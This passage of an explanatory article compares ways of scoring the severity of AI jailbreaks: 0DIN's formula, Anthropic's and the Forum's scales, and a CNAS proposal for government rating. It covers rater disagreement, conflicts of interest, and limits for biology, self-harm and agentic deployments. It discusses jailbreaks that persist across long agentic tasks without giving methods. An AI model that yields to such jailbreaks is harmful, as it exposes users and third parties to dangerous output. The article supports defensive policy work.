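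The score also depends on which models the tester includes. If 0DIN tested ten more models in the example and the jailbreak failed on all of them, the score would drop from 6.95 to about 6.4, though the seven vulnerable models would be no safer.

### Who does the scoring

Developers wrote both of the newer scales and will presumably use them to rate jailbreaks of their own models. A company has a reason to give itself a low score, especially now that a high one could cost it weeks of sales. Resilient Cyber compares this to the way some software vendors run their own systems for rating vulnerabilities. Anthropic's rule against lowering a rating gives limited protection, because Anthropic also sets the initial score.

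Resilient Cyber would prefer an established security body to take over, and favours OWASP, a nonprofit that already has a draft scoring system for AI vulnerabilities. The writer discloses having helped to found the scoring project. Its other founding members include people from Anthropic, Google and Microsoft, so moving the work there would reduce but not remove the developers' influence.

CNAS proposes that the government do the job. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the National Security Agency would receive reports, reproduce each jailbreak, test it on other companies' models and judge its severity. Their rating would have four parts:

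- universality, or how many kinds of request the jailbreak works on
- depth, or whether it survives a long conversation or an agent's task
- unlocks, or how dangerous the resulting material is
- diffusion, or how many people can obtain or reproduce it

It is also useful to rate a jailbreak's depth, meaning whether it works only in a single exchange or throughout a longer task. CNAS cites Anthropic's report that the UK's AI Security Institute developed a jailbreak for single exchanges with Fable 5 within hours, but needed days to extend it to longer agentic tasks. An attacker who wants the model to break into a network needs a jailbreak that works for those longer tasks.

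But the government was not neutral in June. It had been fighting Anthropic over regulation and the military use of Claude, and ITPro notes that the Pentagon had recently labelled the company a supply-chain risk. A source told Axios that the order amounted to a "de-facto licensing regime". Government scientists may be able to rate a jailbreak fairly, but the arrangement would work only if officials had to publish the rating before acting on it, except in a real emergency.

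Independent testers could at least check the scores. iAfrica reports that most public data on model safety comes from developers' own tests, and that Gray Swan's tracker is meant to provide independent data. Gray Swan says it pays for its public evaluations itself and controls the findings, though it also developed new benchmarks with Nvidia, one of the companies it rates.

### Whether raters would agree

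The value of a common scale depends on different people giving the same jailbreak roughly the same rating. Neither Anthropic nor the Forum appears to have published a test of this. They could run one with little effort by giving twenty past jailbreaks to several teams and comparing their ratings.

Raters are most likely to disagree about capability gain. Suppose two raters agree that a jailbreak is public, easy to use and effective against many targets. One thinks existing tools can do the same and scores capability gain 0, while the other sees a small improvement and scores it 1. On Anthropic's scale, the first rater stops at CJS-0, but the second adds the other three scores and may rate the jailbreak several levels higher. The Forum's ceiling should narrow the gap.

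Raters may also disagree about what counts as existing tools. One may include only products that anyone can use without a jailbreak, while another includes models with weak safeguards. They could also run the comparison differently. A fair test must give every model the same starting information, because a weak model may find a flaw easily once somebody tells it which file to read. A rating would be much easier to check if it listed the four separate scores, the date and the tools used as the baseline.

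0DIN's formula should produce more agreement because much of it is counting, so two testers with the same models and prompts ought to get similar numbers. But they would be agreeing about reach, which isn't what the government and Anthropic were arguing about.

Even consistent scores can mislead people who use them for the wrong purpose. Resilient Cyber says that American federal agencies spent years setting repair deadlines by CVSS scores, although research had found that choosing which flaws to fix by severity alone was no better than choosing at random. The civilian cybersecurity agency has since replaced that approach with one that considers whether attackers are exploiting a flaw and whether the affected system is exposed. A jailbreak rating has the same limits. The suspected Chinese use of Amazon's technique would have been a strong reason to act fast, but it wouldn't have changed the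 capability gain.

### Biology, self-harm and agents

Anthropic's scale and the Forum's cover only cybersecurity, and their method would not work well for biology. Anthropic gives a jailbreak more points for helping experts than for helping novices, because novices with hacking tools are already common. In biology, a jailbreak that let a novice do what an expert can do might be the worst kind.

The moving baseline also relies on the fact that publicising a software flaw helps defenders fix it. Once everyone knew about Log4Shell, defenders could scan for it and install a patch. If a recipe for a dangerous virus became public, the next jailbreak to reveal it would also score zero for capability gain, but the publicity would not have made anyone safer.

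The method does even worse with self-harm. A teenager can find information about suicide in a library, so a chatbot that supplies it gives her no new capability. The danger is that the chatbot encourages her at a moment when a person would have tried to help. Raters would need to judge how vulnerable the user is and how persuasive the model's reply might be, and a scale designed for hacking includes neither factor.

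0DIN covers more subjects. *JEF Framework Expansion* (Thal, 2026) announced tests for illicit drugs, chemical and biological threats, genetic manipulation and copyright violations. But these tests measure how much prohibited content a model produces, and the formula has no term for the harm that content could do. Equally complete answers about a copyrighted song and a nerve agent would therefore get the same fidelity score.

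A rating of the technique also leaves out where the model is running. Resilient Cyber points out that jailbreaking a customer-service chatbot is very different from jailbreaking an agent that can change a company's live systems, even if the method is identical. The model's developer often can't see what its customers have connected to it, so each customer has to add that part of the assessment. Resilient Cyber expects most won't, since few did so with CVSS.

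### What a score says about the person who found the flaw

OpenAI considers the severity of a violation when it decides how to respond to a user, but a high jailbreak score does not prove serious misconduct. Suppose a researcher spends months finding a universal jailbreak, stops as soon as she has shown that it works and reports it privately. Her finding may well get a high rating. If a criminal copies a tutorial-level attack from a forum and aims it at a hospital, his jailbreak gets CJS-0, because he could have found the same instructions elsewhere.

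Discoverability comes closest to measuring a researcher's conduct, because the score rises if she posts her method online. But it also rises if a stranger finds and posts the same method. Capability gain depends even less on what she did, and may fall because another company releases a better model.

A developer that punished people according to a jailbreak's severity score would be hardest on those with the most important findings. Researchers who knew this would have good reason to look for trivial jailbreaks or keep quiet about serious ones. When a researcher has tested carefully and reported what she found, a high score is a reason for the developer to fix the model quickly and pay her more.
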